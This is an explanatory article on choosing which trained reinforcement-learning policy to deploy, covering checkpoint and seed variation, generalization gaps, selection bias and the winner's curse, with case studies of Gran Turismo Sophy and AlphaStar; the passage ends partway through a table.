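# Choosing which trained policy to deploy: why strong training performance does not guarantee robustness to new conditions or opponents

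## Candidate policies, training scores and the choice of one to deploy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. This produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Training seldom produces just one. A project to build a racing opponent for a video game, or a walking controller for a robot, may finish with hundreds of policies, many of which score well in training, and its developers have to choose one to release, a step called policy selection. This is difficult because the released policy will meet conditions or opponents that were not in training, and a high training score is often poor evidence of how well it will perform there.

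### Policy, reward and return

A smart thermostat, an example from *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The environment is the house, with its heater, its walls and the weather outside. Every few minutes the policy reads the temperature and sets the heater. The reward might be minus the number of degrees between the room and the temperature the owner asked for, so that a room two degrees too cold earns −2. One complete stretch of interaction, say a day, is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over it:

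return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

The same policy gets different returns on different days because the weather varies and people open windows. Developers therefore care about the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π, which is the average return over all the episodes that π could produce. For most realistic environments nobody can compute J exactly, so developers estimate it by running the policy for a number of episodes and averaging the returns. The training score is such an average, taken under the conditions and opponents used in training.

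### Where hundreds of candidates come from

Training changes a policy in many small steps, and the software saves copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete policy that could be deployed. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to stand on one leg and got hundreds of checkpoints from a single run. The training reward levelled off once the policy could follow the reference motions, and it was essentially uncorrelated with how often the robot held a clean stance in a different simulator. That success rate varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints. The team tested every checkpoint on 90 validation motions with sensor noise added and deployed the best, from step 262,000, which was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. On 90 other motions, held out from both training and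 checkpoint selection, it kept a clean stance 89 times.

Performance fluctuates like this partly because a policy generates the data it learns from. Each update changes what the agent experiences next, and a limited sample of that experience can lead to an update that makes the policy worse. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) measured this degradation on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 runs each. They estimated the return of every policy produced during training from 500 fixed starting states. Their measure is 0 when the current policy is the best so far and 1 when it has fallen to the run's average or below. The median was 0.02 on a lunar-landing task and 0.44 on a two-legged walking task.

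They then compared three ways of choosing a policy from a run. The first takes the last policy, the second takes the one with the best recent training score, and the third spends about a fifth more interaction on fresh episodes and takes the best scorer on those. Excluding ties, the choice based on fresh episodes beat the last policy in 66% of comparisons when degradation was low, 95% when it was moderate and 100% when it was high. It beat the choice based on training score in 75%, 88% and 92% of comparisons at the same three levels. The losses from choosing badly were often modest. In 20 of the 21 combinations of task and training phase, taking the last policy typically recovered more than three quarters of the available improvement over the run's worst policy. The fresh episodes came from the same environment as the training episodes, so the result is about finding the best policy for familiar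 conditions.

A policy's skills can also change while its average score stays flat. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), which trains agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, cites earlier work on the series that observed subtle but meaningful differences in driving between checkpoints after training had converged. Its researchers first discarded checkpoints that missed thresholds for the driving style they wanted, then ran the rest on all 552 cars. For robot policies in supervised pretraining, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that the chance of at least one success in many attempts peaked and declined earlier than the average success rate did. Later checkpoints became more reliable on average but lost the ability to do some tasks that earlier ones had occasionally completed. Two checkpoints with similar average success also performed differently after further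 training.

Other candidates come from repeating the run with a different seed. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the exploratory actions, and runs that differ only in seed yield different policies. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds for a peg-insertion task produced policies that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This works in simulation but needs timing and gripper control that a physical robot may not have. The researchers trained several seeds and chose the policy with the highest success rate when random noise disturbed its actions. In their experience, this measure correlated well with success on the real robot.

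Developers also vary the reward and the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the size of the network. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten reward functions in each of four rounds, and trained agents on five of them per round. They repeated the whole process ten times, which produced 200 intermediate policies before the final ones. A production-level agent for the game needs about ten days of training on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the intermediate policies got only a fifth of the usual training. Policies trained on different rewards have training scores in different units, so their raw scores can't be meaningfully compared.

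These sources multiply, so five reward functions, four hyperparameter settings, five seeds and twenty checkpoints per run make 2,000 candidate policies. The pool is the set from which developers finally choose.

### Training conditions and deployment conditions

The training distribution is the range of conditions used in training, together with how often each occurs. The deployment distribution is the range of conditions the policy meets once deployed, again with how often each occurs. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe both using a "context", a value that stays fixed during an episode and determines everything that varies from one episode to the next. In a video game, the context is the level. For a self-driving car it includes the city, the weather and the road surface, and for a system that recommends treatments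 it is the patient. In Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range of levels.

The generalization gap is the loss in expected return between the two distributions:

gap(π) = J(π, training conditions) − J(π, deployment conditions)

Developers cannot observe how a policy performs in deployment before they deploy it, so they estimate this by testing it under held-out conditions. The estimate is good only to the extent that those conditions resemble the real ones.

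A policy can have a small gap between its training and held-out scores and still perform badly. Suppose policy A scores 90 in training and 70 on held-out conditions, a gap of 20, while policy B scores 65 and 60, a gap of 5. A policy that acts at random might score 10 on both and have no gap. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies first by their performance on the test conditions, and using the gap to break ties or to inform users who need assurance more than a high average. They also see a case for preferring a policy like B in a new setting, since its score has shifted less, but this relies on a guess that a policy that lost little under one change of conditions will lose little under another.

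### New environments and new players

The thermostat's environment changes if it moves to a draughty house, where the same heater setting has a different effect, or if its owner starts to care more about the bill than about comfort. Games, traffic and household robots also involve other agents, who have their own habits and respond to what the policy does. Kirk and colleagues point out that these agents can be treated mathematically as part of the environment, but leave them out of their survey because the methods for dealing with them tend to be quite different. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of learning agents, isolates the social part by placing agents in a physical setting familiar from training with others they did not encounter in training.

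*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show how an agent can fail with new partners on a task it has mastered. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Under self-play, in which an agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself, a pair settles on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. The convention works perfectly within the pair, but if red is matched with a blue agent from another run that learned the reverse, both head for the same square. Agents trained with a varied set of partners did better with new partners on the original grid but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained by self-play on many randomly generated grids coped with both new partners and new grids. On the original grid,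 which was left out of their training, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player.

Varied training environments are not always enough, despite that result. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging task in which both agents must reach the same goal and stay there. Agents trained by self-play over many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both position and partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents whose training had varied both. A candidate that passes on new maps may therefore still fail with new players, so a selection test has to include whichever kind of novelty the policy will face in deployment.

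### Average, worst case and rank

"Which policy is best?" can mean several things. The table gives invented win percentages for two racing policies.

| Test case | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry track | 90 | 65 |
| Wet track | 90 | 65 |
| Aggressive opponent | 30 | 65 |

Policy A has a higher average win rate than policy B (70% versus 65%), but against the aggressive opponent, its worst case, A wins only 30% of the time while B still wins 65%. Which policy is better depends on how much weight the person choosing gives to the aggressive opponent.

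Ranking two policies is also a different task from measuring how well each performs. Suppose policy A's true success rate is 80% and policy B's is 60%, but a simulator estimates them at 45% and 30%. Both estimates are far too low, yet a developer who relies on them still picks A. If the true rates are instead 71% and 69% and the simulator estimates 69% and 71%, each estimate is off by only two points, but the developer picks the worse policy.

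Tests with real robots provide examples close to both cases. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of policies on two-armed robots and in a simulated copy of the scene. In eight of nine comparisons, the same policy had the higher success rate in simulation and in the real trials, although the simulated rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the remaining comparison, one policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 35% and 73.75%. Each policy had only 20 real trials, so the real difference was eight successes against seven, and it is far from certain which policy was better. The simulation's error was to produce such a large difference. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned model predicted success rates with an average error of 2.41 percentage points, but it gave the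 same rate to two policies whose real success counts differed by one.

Some mistakes in ranking the candidates matter little. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tests simulators for robot policies, treats selection as often a relative decision, in which the order can matter more than exact success rates. One of its measures weights each misordered pair by the real difference in performance, so swapping two near-equal policies barely affects it. Absolute scores also matter when releasing none of the candidates is an option, because even the best one may fail too often to deploy.

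### The selection problem

Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, put these pieces into one formal statement. There is a pool of candidate policies and a set of test cases. A test case is one condition or opponent on which developers run and score a candidate, such as a wet track or a particular rival. The results fill a table, the result matrix, whose entry A(i, π) is the average outcome of policy π on test case i. Each test case has a weight wᵢ that expresses its importance, and the weights add up to 1. A candidate's test score is the weighted average

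score(π) = w₁A(1, π) + w₂A(2, π) + … + wₙA(n, π)

and the developers deploy the candidate with the highest score. With equal weights, policy A in the table above wins by 70 to 65. If the aggressive opponent gets half the weight and each track condition a quarter, A drops to 60, and B, still at 65, wins.

This settles the matter in principle, but the number of runs needed to fill the matrix is the number of candidates times the number of test cases times the repetitions needed to average out luck. One of Morrill and colleagues' own experiments used 46 Gran Turismo policies both as candidates and as opponents, which gives 2,116 entries. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics project in which testing 181 saved checkpoints on four tasks, with 100 scenarios per task, would have taken 72,400 runs. The researchers reduced this to 7,980 by first screening the checkpoints on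 part of the tasks, but a checkpoint that does poorly in the screening is not tested on the rest, where it might have done well.

Simulated runs need only computing time, but some test cases need human players, and a robot needs someone to put the objects back after every trial. Validation loss requires no trials, since it measures how far a robot policy's actions depart from recorded ones. But Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) point out in *RACE* that it can rank checkpoints differently from their success in deployment. Morrill and colleagues still run trials but reduce the number of test cases, using an algorithm called RPOSST that looks for a few to represent the full set.

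The pool of candidates and the weights may both change after the developers have settled on a test. In Morrill and colleagues' racing example, one training run produces aggressive, collision-prone drivers and another produces polite ones. Nobody yet knows which the game will need, so the test has to measure both accurately. The weights change if game designers later ask for fewer off-track infractions or decide that riskier racing lines are acceptable. The formula also takes the set of test cases as given, so a candidate loses no points for failing in a deployment situation that no test case resembles.

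## How Gran Turismo Sophy's racing policy was chosen in 2021

In 2021 Sony AI raced an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy against four of the world's best players of the driving game Gran Turismo Sport. Sophy lost the first event in July and won the rematch in October. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe step by step how they chose the policies for the October event.

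### Policies that kept changing after convergence

Sophy learned to get around a track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days, cutting tenths of a second from its lap times, until training converged and the times stopped improving.

Its other skills kept shifting after that. The agent was still exploring, and each update used a random sample from its replay buffer, a store of recent driving experience. If the samples included few examples of a situation, the policy could lose the matching skill between one epoch (6,000 updates) and the next. Wurman and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing the buffer by type of situation and fixing each type's share of every update, but successive policies still differed in small ways. One might be slightly better at the slipstream pass, in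 which a car follows a rival closely to reduce air resistance and then pulls out to overtake, but slightly worse at the chicane, a tight sequence of alternating bends. When the team measured the slipstream skill between epochs 1,000 and 2,000, the success rate rose and fell even with the best training setup. No checkpoint was therefore an obvious choice.

### From thousands of policies to a few

The team saved policies at regular intervals during training and accumulated thousands across its experiments. It first tested each one in a single race scenario against other AI drivers, recording lap time, collisions and off-track driving. It kept the policies on the Pareto frontier of these measures, meaning those for which no other policy was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose policy A laps in 194 seconds with two collisions, policy B in 193 seconds with one,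 and policy C in 195 seconds with none. A is dropped because B is faster and has fewer collisions, while C stays because it is the only one with no collisions. This way, the team did not have to decide how many seconds a collision is worth. But because the filter used only one scenario, it could discard a policy that would have performed well in others.

The remaining candidates went through the team's "n-athlon", a fixed set of test scenarios. Some measured overall racing performance against a common set of opponents, and others isolated a skill such as the start or the slipstream pass. The team scored every policy on every scenario and combined the results in one ranked spreadsheet, in effect a result matrix. Several of these skills also had their own training scenarios, which the team designed with advice from a retired competitive driver. For those skills, the n-athlon tested whether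 a policy had retained what it practised. It was less informative about situations that nobody had thought to include. Morrill and colleagues, also at Sony AI, describe the Sophy tests as hand-calibrated, and designed RPOSST to automate such work.

A human committee then reviewed the spreadsheet, plots and videos, and picked a small group of policies that looked the most competitive and the best behaved. Behaviour was hard to score because racing rules on contact between cars are ambiguous, and the stewards who give penalties consider the context of each incident. The game's data showed that two cars had touched but not whether either deserved a penalty. When the team tried to model blame more precisely in the reward, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive.

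The finalists then competed in a round-robin tournament, with several races between each pair. The tournament used the real event's scoring, which gave 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to eighth place and added up the points of a team's four cars. A team that finished second, third, fourth and fifth would get 23 points, while one that finished first, sixth, seventh and eighth would get only 16. The committee also looked at collisions, and chose the policies that seemed most likely to beat the human drivers without getting many penalties.

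The last candidates drove short races against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game, and the drivers' subjective impressions counted in the final decision. This was the only stage with human opponents, and it could lead the team to reject every candidate. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that a week before the July event, the studio's testers found the agents ramming opponents on purpose and blocking aggressively. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify a driver for this. The team changed the rewards, then trained and tested new agents, all within the week. A policy for racing in traffic normally took 7 to 12 days to train, so the team can't have had much time to compare candidates before the event.

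### The July defeat

Four copies of Sophy raced as a team against four top Japanese drivers on three tracks. A Sophy car won at both Dragon Trail Seaside and Lago Maggiore, which left Sophy's team ahead by 40 points to 38. The final race, at the Circuit de la Sarthe, counted double. The humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh in that race and won the event 86–70.

Sophy lost despite its speed. In separate time trials, where each driver has the track to themselves, it had beaten three other leading players, including Igor Fraga by 1.8 seconds at Sarthe. According to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), Sophy's qualifying lap for the Sarthe race was nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans' laps. Yet its leading car spent most of the race in third place, about a second behind the car in front. The researchers found three faults and traced them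 to what the agent had or hadn't encountered in training.

One car, Sophy Jaune, spun off the track on the sixth lap. Each July agent contained two policies, one for driving alone and one for racing in traffic, because the team couldn't make the traffic policy fast enough to use throughout. According to the logs, Sophy Jaune had switched to the traffic policy in the middle of a turn. That policy normally took a more cautious line through the corner and couldn't control a car that arrived at the other policy's speed and position. Neither policy had learned to take over from the other in mid-corner. For October, the team trained a single, deeper network for both jobs and rebalanced the training scenarios so that it practised both. Sony AI doesn't mention adding a test for this fault.

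After the spin, Sophy Jaune was alone on the track, and it drove the fastest lap of the night. This suggested that the agent slowed down when other cars were around, even distant ones. To check, the researchers placed an opponent about 60 metres ahead, and Sophy again drove more slowly than it could. It hesitated when a car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, and the replay buffer contained very few examples with an opponent at 30 to 75 metres. With so little experience, the policy relied too heavily on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, although other inputs gave that car's exact distance and speed. The researchers removed the crude input and added training scenarios in which Sophy had to catch an opponent 30 to 70 metres ahead. They also added "slowdown" tests for every track, which measured whether a policy lost speed unnecessarily when an opponent was far ahead. Tests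 of solo laps and close racing might never have exposed this fault, because a policy with it could have done well in both.

The remaining fault appeared on the last lap at Sarthe. Sophy Orange used the slipstream to overtake Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, but Yamanaka then used Sophy's slipstream to pass it on the next straight. Replays showed that Sophy had braked and let him through. Its training opponents had been too weak to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of being overtaken. The team trained a series of stronger but well-behaved opponents. It also recreated Yamanaka's pass as a test for braking and timidity, and discarded policies that gave way. Some policies still did, which implies that better training had not removed the fault from every candidate.

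### The October win and the Sarthe starter

The rematch came 111 days later, with the same human team, cars and tracks. Sophy's cars took the first two places in every race.

| Points, Sophy–humans | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore together | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe (double points) | 30–48 | 50–28 |
| Total | 70–86 | 104–52 |

The new tests may not explain the turnaround, because the network, input features, rewards, training scenarios and training opponents had all changed as well, and each event consisted of only three races. Wurman and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, on several parts of the training. In races against a slightly weaker version of Sophy, for example, removing the reward for passing cut the average team score from 19.7 points to 14.9. They report no equivalent experiment for selection, such as applying the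 July tests and the October tests to the same October pool of candidates and racing the two winners against the same opponents. The October result therefore shows that the whole revised process produced a winning team, but not how much the choice among candidates contributed.

At Sarthe the October team used two policies after all. All eight cars start from a standstill close to a chicane and reach it together. Eight Sophy agents might get through fairly smoothly, but with human drivers the start was always chaotic and cars bumped into one another. A tournament among Sophy policies could therefore make a starting policy look safer than it was. The team tried many variations of the reward before it found a starting policy that its test drivers accepted and that didn't give up too many places. This policy drove the first 2,100 metres, and a slightly more competitive one drove the rest of the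 race. In July the switch had instead depended on traffic and could happen in the middle of a corner.

Although Sophy used the specialist policy for the start, its car in pole position collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place before recovering to win. Immediately afterwards, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which Sophy used the starter policy for the whole race, with similar results. One informal race is not enough to show that the two policies were equally good, but it gave no sign that the more competitive policy was needed.

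### How DeepMind chose its AlphaStar agents

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced a similar choice with AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In StarCraft, as in rock-paper-scissors, one strategy can beat a second and lose to a third, so there may be no single best agent. AlphaStar trained in a "league", a growing population of agents that played against one another. Some had individual goals, such as beating a particular rival.

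For the matches against two professionals in December 2018, DeepMind drew agents at random from the league's Nash distribution, according to its paper *AlphaStar* (2019). This distribution gives each agent a weight, chosen so that no member of the league can gain an advantage on average against the resulting mixture. If a league had three agents, one always playing rock, one paper and one scissors, each would get a weight of one third. DeepMind removed each agent from the draw once it had been picked, so a professional faced a different agent in each game.

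AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. The project's leader says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals* episode that he had expected to lose the first match 5–0. He also says that two of the ten agents used "cheesy" strategies, sneaky gambles such as hiding buildings near the enemy base, and that the agents were far from unbeatable. Such a gamble works best on an opponent who isn't expecting it, and neither professional played the same agent twice. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, mentions friends who wanted to see a professional play one agent repeatedly, to find out whether the human could learn to exploit it.

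The Nash distribution also covers only the strategies that exist in the league, and a human may use others. This is a general weakness of self-play. DeepMind later trained a version that had to move the game's camera as a human player does, and internally rated it almost equal to the version that had won. MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game. According to Irpan, the agent couldn't deal with "drops", in which a player lands units from the air, and wasted time marching its army back and forth across the map.

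For the online games of 2019, the training design determined which agents to enter. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained one main agent for each of the game's three playable races. The league produced almost 900 saved players, but many were "exploiters", trained to expose weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole and not necessarily robust themselves. The researchers entered the three main agents after 27 days of league training and again at the end, after 44 days. To check the main agents' robustness, they also ran a tournament against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies, in which the main agents' results improved over time.

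The final AlphaStar agents played 30 games per race under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of the game's rated human players. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The system now used a single network for each race, so it lacked the variety that had helped protect it in 2018. In October 2019, DeepMind published a comment from MaNa, who praised the games but said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

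## What picking the top training score does statistically

Sony AI cut thousands of saved racing policies down to a handful largely by comparing their measured scores. A policy's score comes from a limited number of episodes, and it is too high if those episodes happened to suit the policy. The top scorer in a large pool probably got there partly through this kind of luck, so its score will tend to fall if measured again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

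*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three alternatives whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a random error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so anyone who chooses it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a clearly better alternative needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm this shrinkage in a correction to some of the paper's simulation results.

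### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a developer has 100 robot policies whose true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and runs each policy 25 times. Chance gives each measured rate an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring policy will score about 78%. But real differences between policies account for only a fifth of the variance in the scores (25 out of 125), so a fifth of that policy's 28-point lead over the average is real, and its true success rate is about 56%.

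With 400 runs per policy, the error falls to 2.5 points. The winner then scores about 64%, and its true success rate is about 61%. The extra runs bring the winner's score closer to its true success rate and also lead to a better choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder the more of the estimate is likely to be noise. If every candidate has had the same number of runs, this lowers the winner's score but leaves the order unchanged. If the numbers of runs differ, it can change the order too. In the same pool, a policy with 9 successes in 10 runs has an expected true rate of about 54%, while one with 140 successes in 200 runs has an expected true rate of about 63%.

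Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem in machine learning. They tuned a classifier's hyperparameters to minimise an error estimate based on 64 data points, and repeated this on 1,000 random datasets. The estimate kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 tuning steps, then slowly rose as the tuning began to fit noise in the sample. They also compared a simple classifier with a more flexible one that had a separate setting for each input feature. On eight of 13 standard datasets, the flexible classifier had the better selection score but the higher test error. On one, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple classifier.

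Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection score, because random errors can change how the candidates rank. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large body of tuning results and found that overfitting to the selection score was more common than previously assumed, usually mild and occasionally severe.

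### Lucky seeds

In reinforcement learning, the random seed is another source of luck, and its effect depends on what the developers keep. If they deploy the policy that a lucky seed produced, they keep its skill and only need to check on fresh episodes that the skill is real. If they keep only the hyperparameters and retrain, a new seed may produce a much worse policy.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured this second risk in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. One of their tasks was Acrobot, in which a policy must swing up a simulated two-jointed arm and a lower score is better. The automatic tuning tool DEHB found settings that scored 70.6 on the single seed used for tuning but averaged 341.3 on separate test seeds. Random search did slightly worse on the tuning seed, with 77.8, but much better on the test seeds, with 136.8.

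Tuning on several seeds helped only up to a point. Random search improved to 98.8 on the test seeds with three tuning seeds, but scored 116.8 with five and 100.1 with ten. DEHB's test score got worse, reaching about 465 with five or ten tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search itself harder. They recommend fixing separate training and test sets before tuning starts, tuning on several seeds, and reporting the chosen settings' results on seeds not used for tuning.

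The number of environments used for tuning also matters. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which researchers tuned on some of six environments and then evaluated on all six. The conclusions varied more when the researchers tuned with three seeds instead of 100, and even with 100 seeds, they varied more when the researchers tuned on two environments instead of three.

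*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows how using only a few seeds can reverse a comparison. Metoyer ran two searches for extra rewards that would help agents learn two gridworld tasks. One used CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on promising regions, and the other drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 rewards, with three training seeds per task. Metoyer then retrained agents with the top three rewards from each search on ten fresh seeds per task.

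| Search method | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES rewards led during the search but trailed on fresh seeds. Metoyer offers the winner's curse as a possible explanation for the drop. It can't fully explain the drop, because the random-search finalists were also the best of 120 and their scores rose. Candidates in the same batch shared seeds, so an unusually hard or easy set could have shifted the scores of a whole batch. The ten-seed scores then decided which reward from each search went forward, so they were selection scores too. Metoyer used another 20 seeds per task for the final comparison.

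### The best of n candidates

Even a perfectly measured training score has another limitation, because deployment conditions differ from training conditions. A simple model shows how much this costs. Express each candidate's training score and deployment performance as a number of standard deviations above or below the pool's average, and let r be the correlation between the two. If both follow a normal distribution, a candidate with training score x has an expected deployment performance of r × x. For the candidate with the highest of n training scores, this gives

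expected gain in deployment = r × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| Candidates (n) | mₙ | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.92 |

With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.3 between training and deployment scores, the policy with the top training score is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above average in training but only 0.75 in deployment. Suppose the candidates win an average of 50% of their races in deployment, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The chosen policy would then win 56% on average, while the pool's best policy for deployment would win about 70%. The chosen policy also has about a 22% chance of doing worse in deployment than the pool's average.

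Training more candidates is an inefficient way to improve on this. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises the selected policy's expected deployment performance by 0.22 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.25 gained by using a selection score that correlates at 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the correlation is negative, a larger pool lowers expected deployment performance, because the policy with the highest training score then tends to be worse than average in deployment.

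Longer testing under training conditions can raise r only up to a limit. If measurement errors are unrelated to deployment performance, r is the product of two correlations: one between the measured score and true training performance, and one between true training performance and deployment performance. If these are 0.9 and 0.33, r is about 0.3. Unlimited testing would raise the first correlation to 1, but the gain from choosing among 100 candidates would rise only from 0.75 to about 0.84. To do much better, the developers would have to test the candidates under conditions closer to deployment.

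### When familiar and shifted performance rise together

A correlation as low as 0.3 is not inevitable, and image recognition provides striking evidence of much higher ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar kinds of images with its accuracy on shifted ones. One familiar set was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and one shifted set was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had collected in a similar way. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the results of 1,060 models fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.997. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

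For satellite photographs from later years, the linear fit between accuracy on familiar and shifted images had an R² of 0.984. Models usually lost accuracy on the shifted images but kept nearly the same ranking. In the cases that Miller and colleagues examined most closely, changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result on another image benchmark, where larger models were more accurate on shifted images but their higher accuracy on familiar images explained the improvement. If policies behaved this way, developers could pick the one with the top training score.

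Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection, models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so random seeds were not the main cause. Such wide differences between models with equal scores are a sign of underspecification, which means that many models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data.

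Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can even have lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks for Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, those with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. This pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, so comparing many finished models may hide a trade-off between checkpoints from a single training run. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, and they warn that selecting models only by their accuracy on familiar data can miss the best ones for new conditions.

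A reversal can occur when models rely on a clue that helps in training and misleads elsewhere, such as the background of a photograph. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

The overall correlation can also hide groups of test images on which it reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm to search for groups of shifted images on which the usual pattern failed, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 on a selected group of up to 1,000 photographs. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a group that made up 77% of the images.

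An algorithm that searches for negative correlations might find them by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and tested the result on others. Randomly selected groups kept the strong positive correlation. Groups of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone did not explain the reversal. A developer who trusted the overall correlation would do badly if deployment conditions resembled one of the reversed groups. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show the positive pattern because they leave out harmful shifts.

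### Why the correlation weakens among finalists

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from which models the researchers compared. Miller and colleagues included everything from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, at every stage of training. Developers choosing a policy for release have already discarded the bad ones, so the remaining training scores lie close together. This narrow spread lowers the correlation, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

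Suppose the finalists' training scores have u times the standard deviation of the full pool's scores. If deployment performance still follows the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, the correlation among the finalists is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The term u²r² is the variation in deployment performance that training scores still explain, and 1 − r² is the scatter, which does not change. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.09 / √0.198, or about 0.20. The underlying relationship is the same as before, but the scatter is now much larger than the variation that training scores explain.

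Very tight relationships survive this better. Applied to three of Miller and colleagues' fits, with a tenth of the original spread on their transformed scale, the formula gives:

| Shifted images | Correlation, all models | Correlation, finalists |
|---|---|---|
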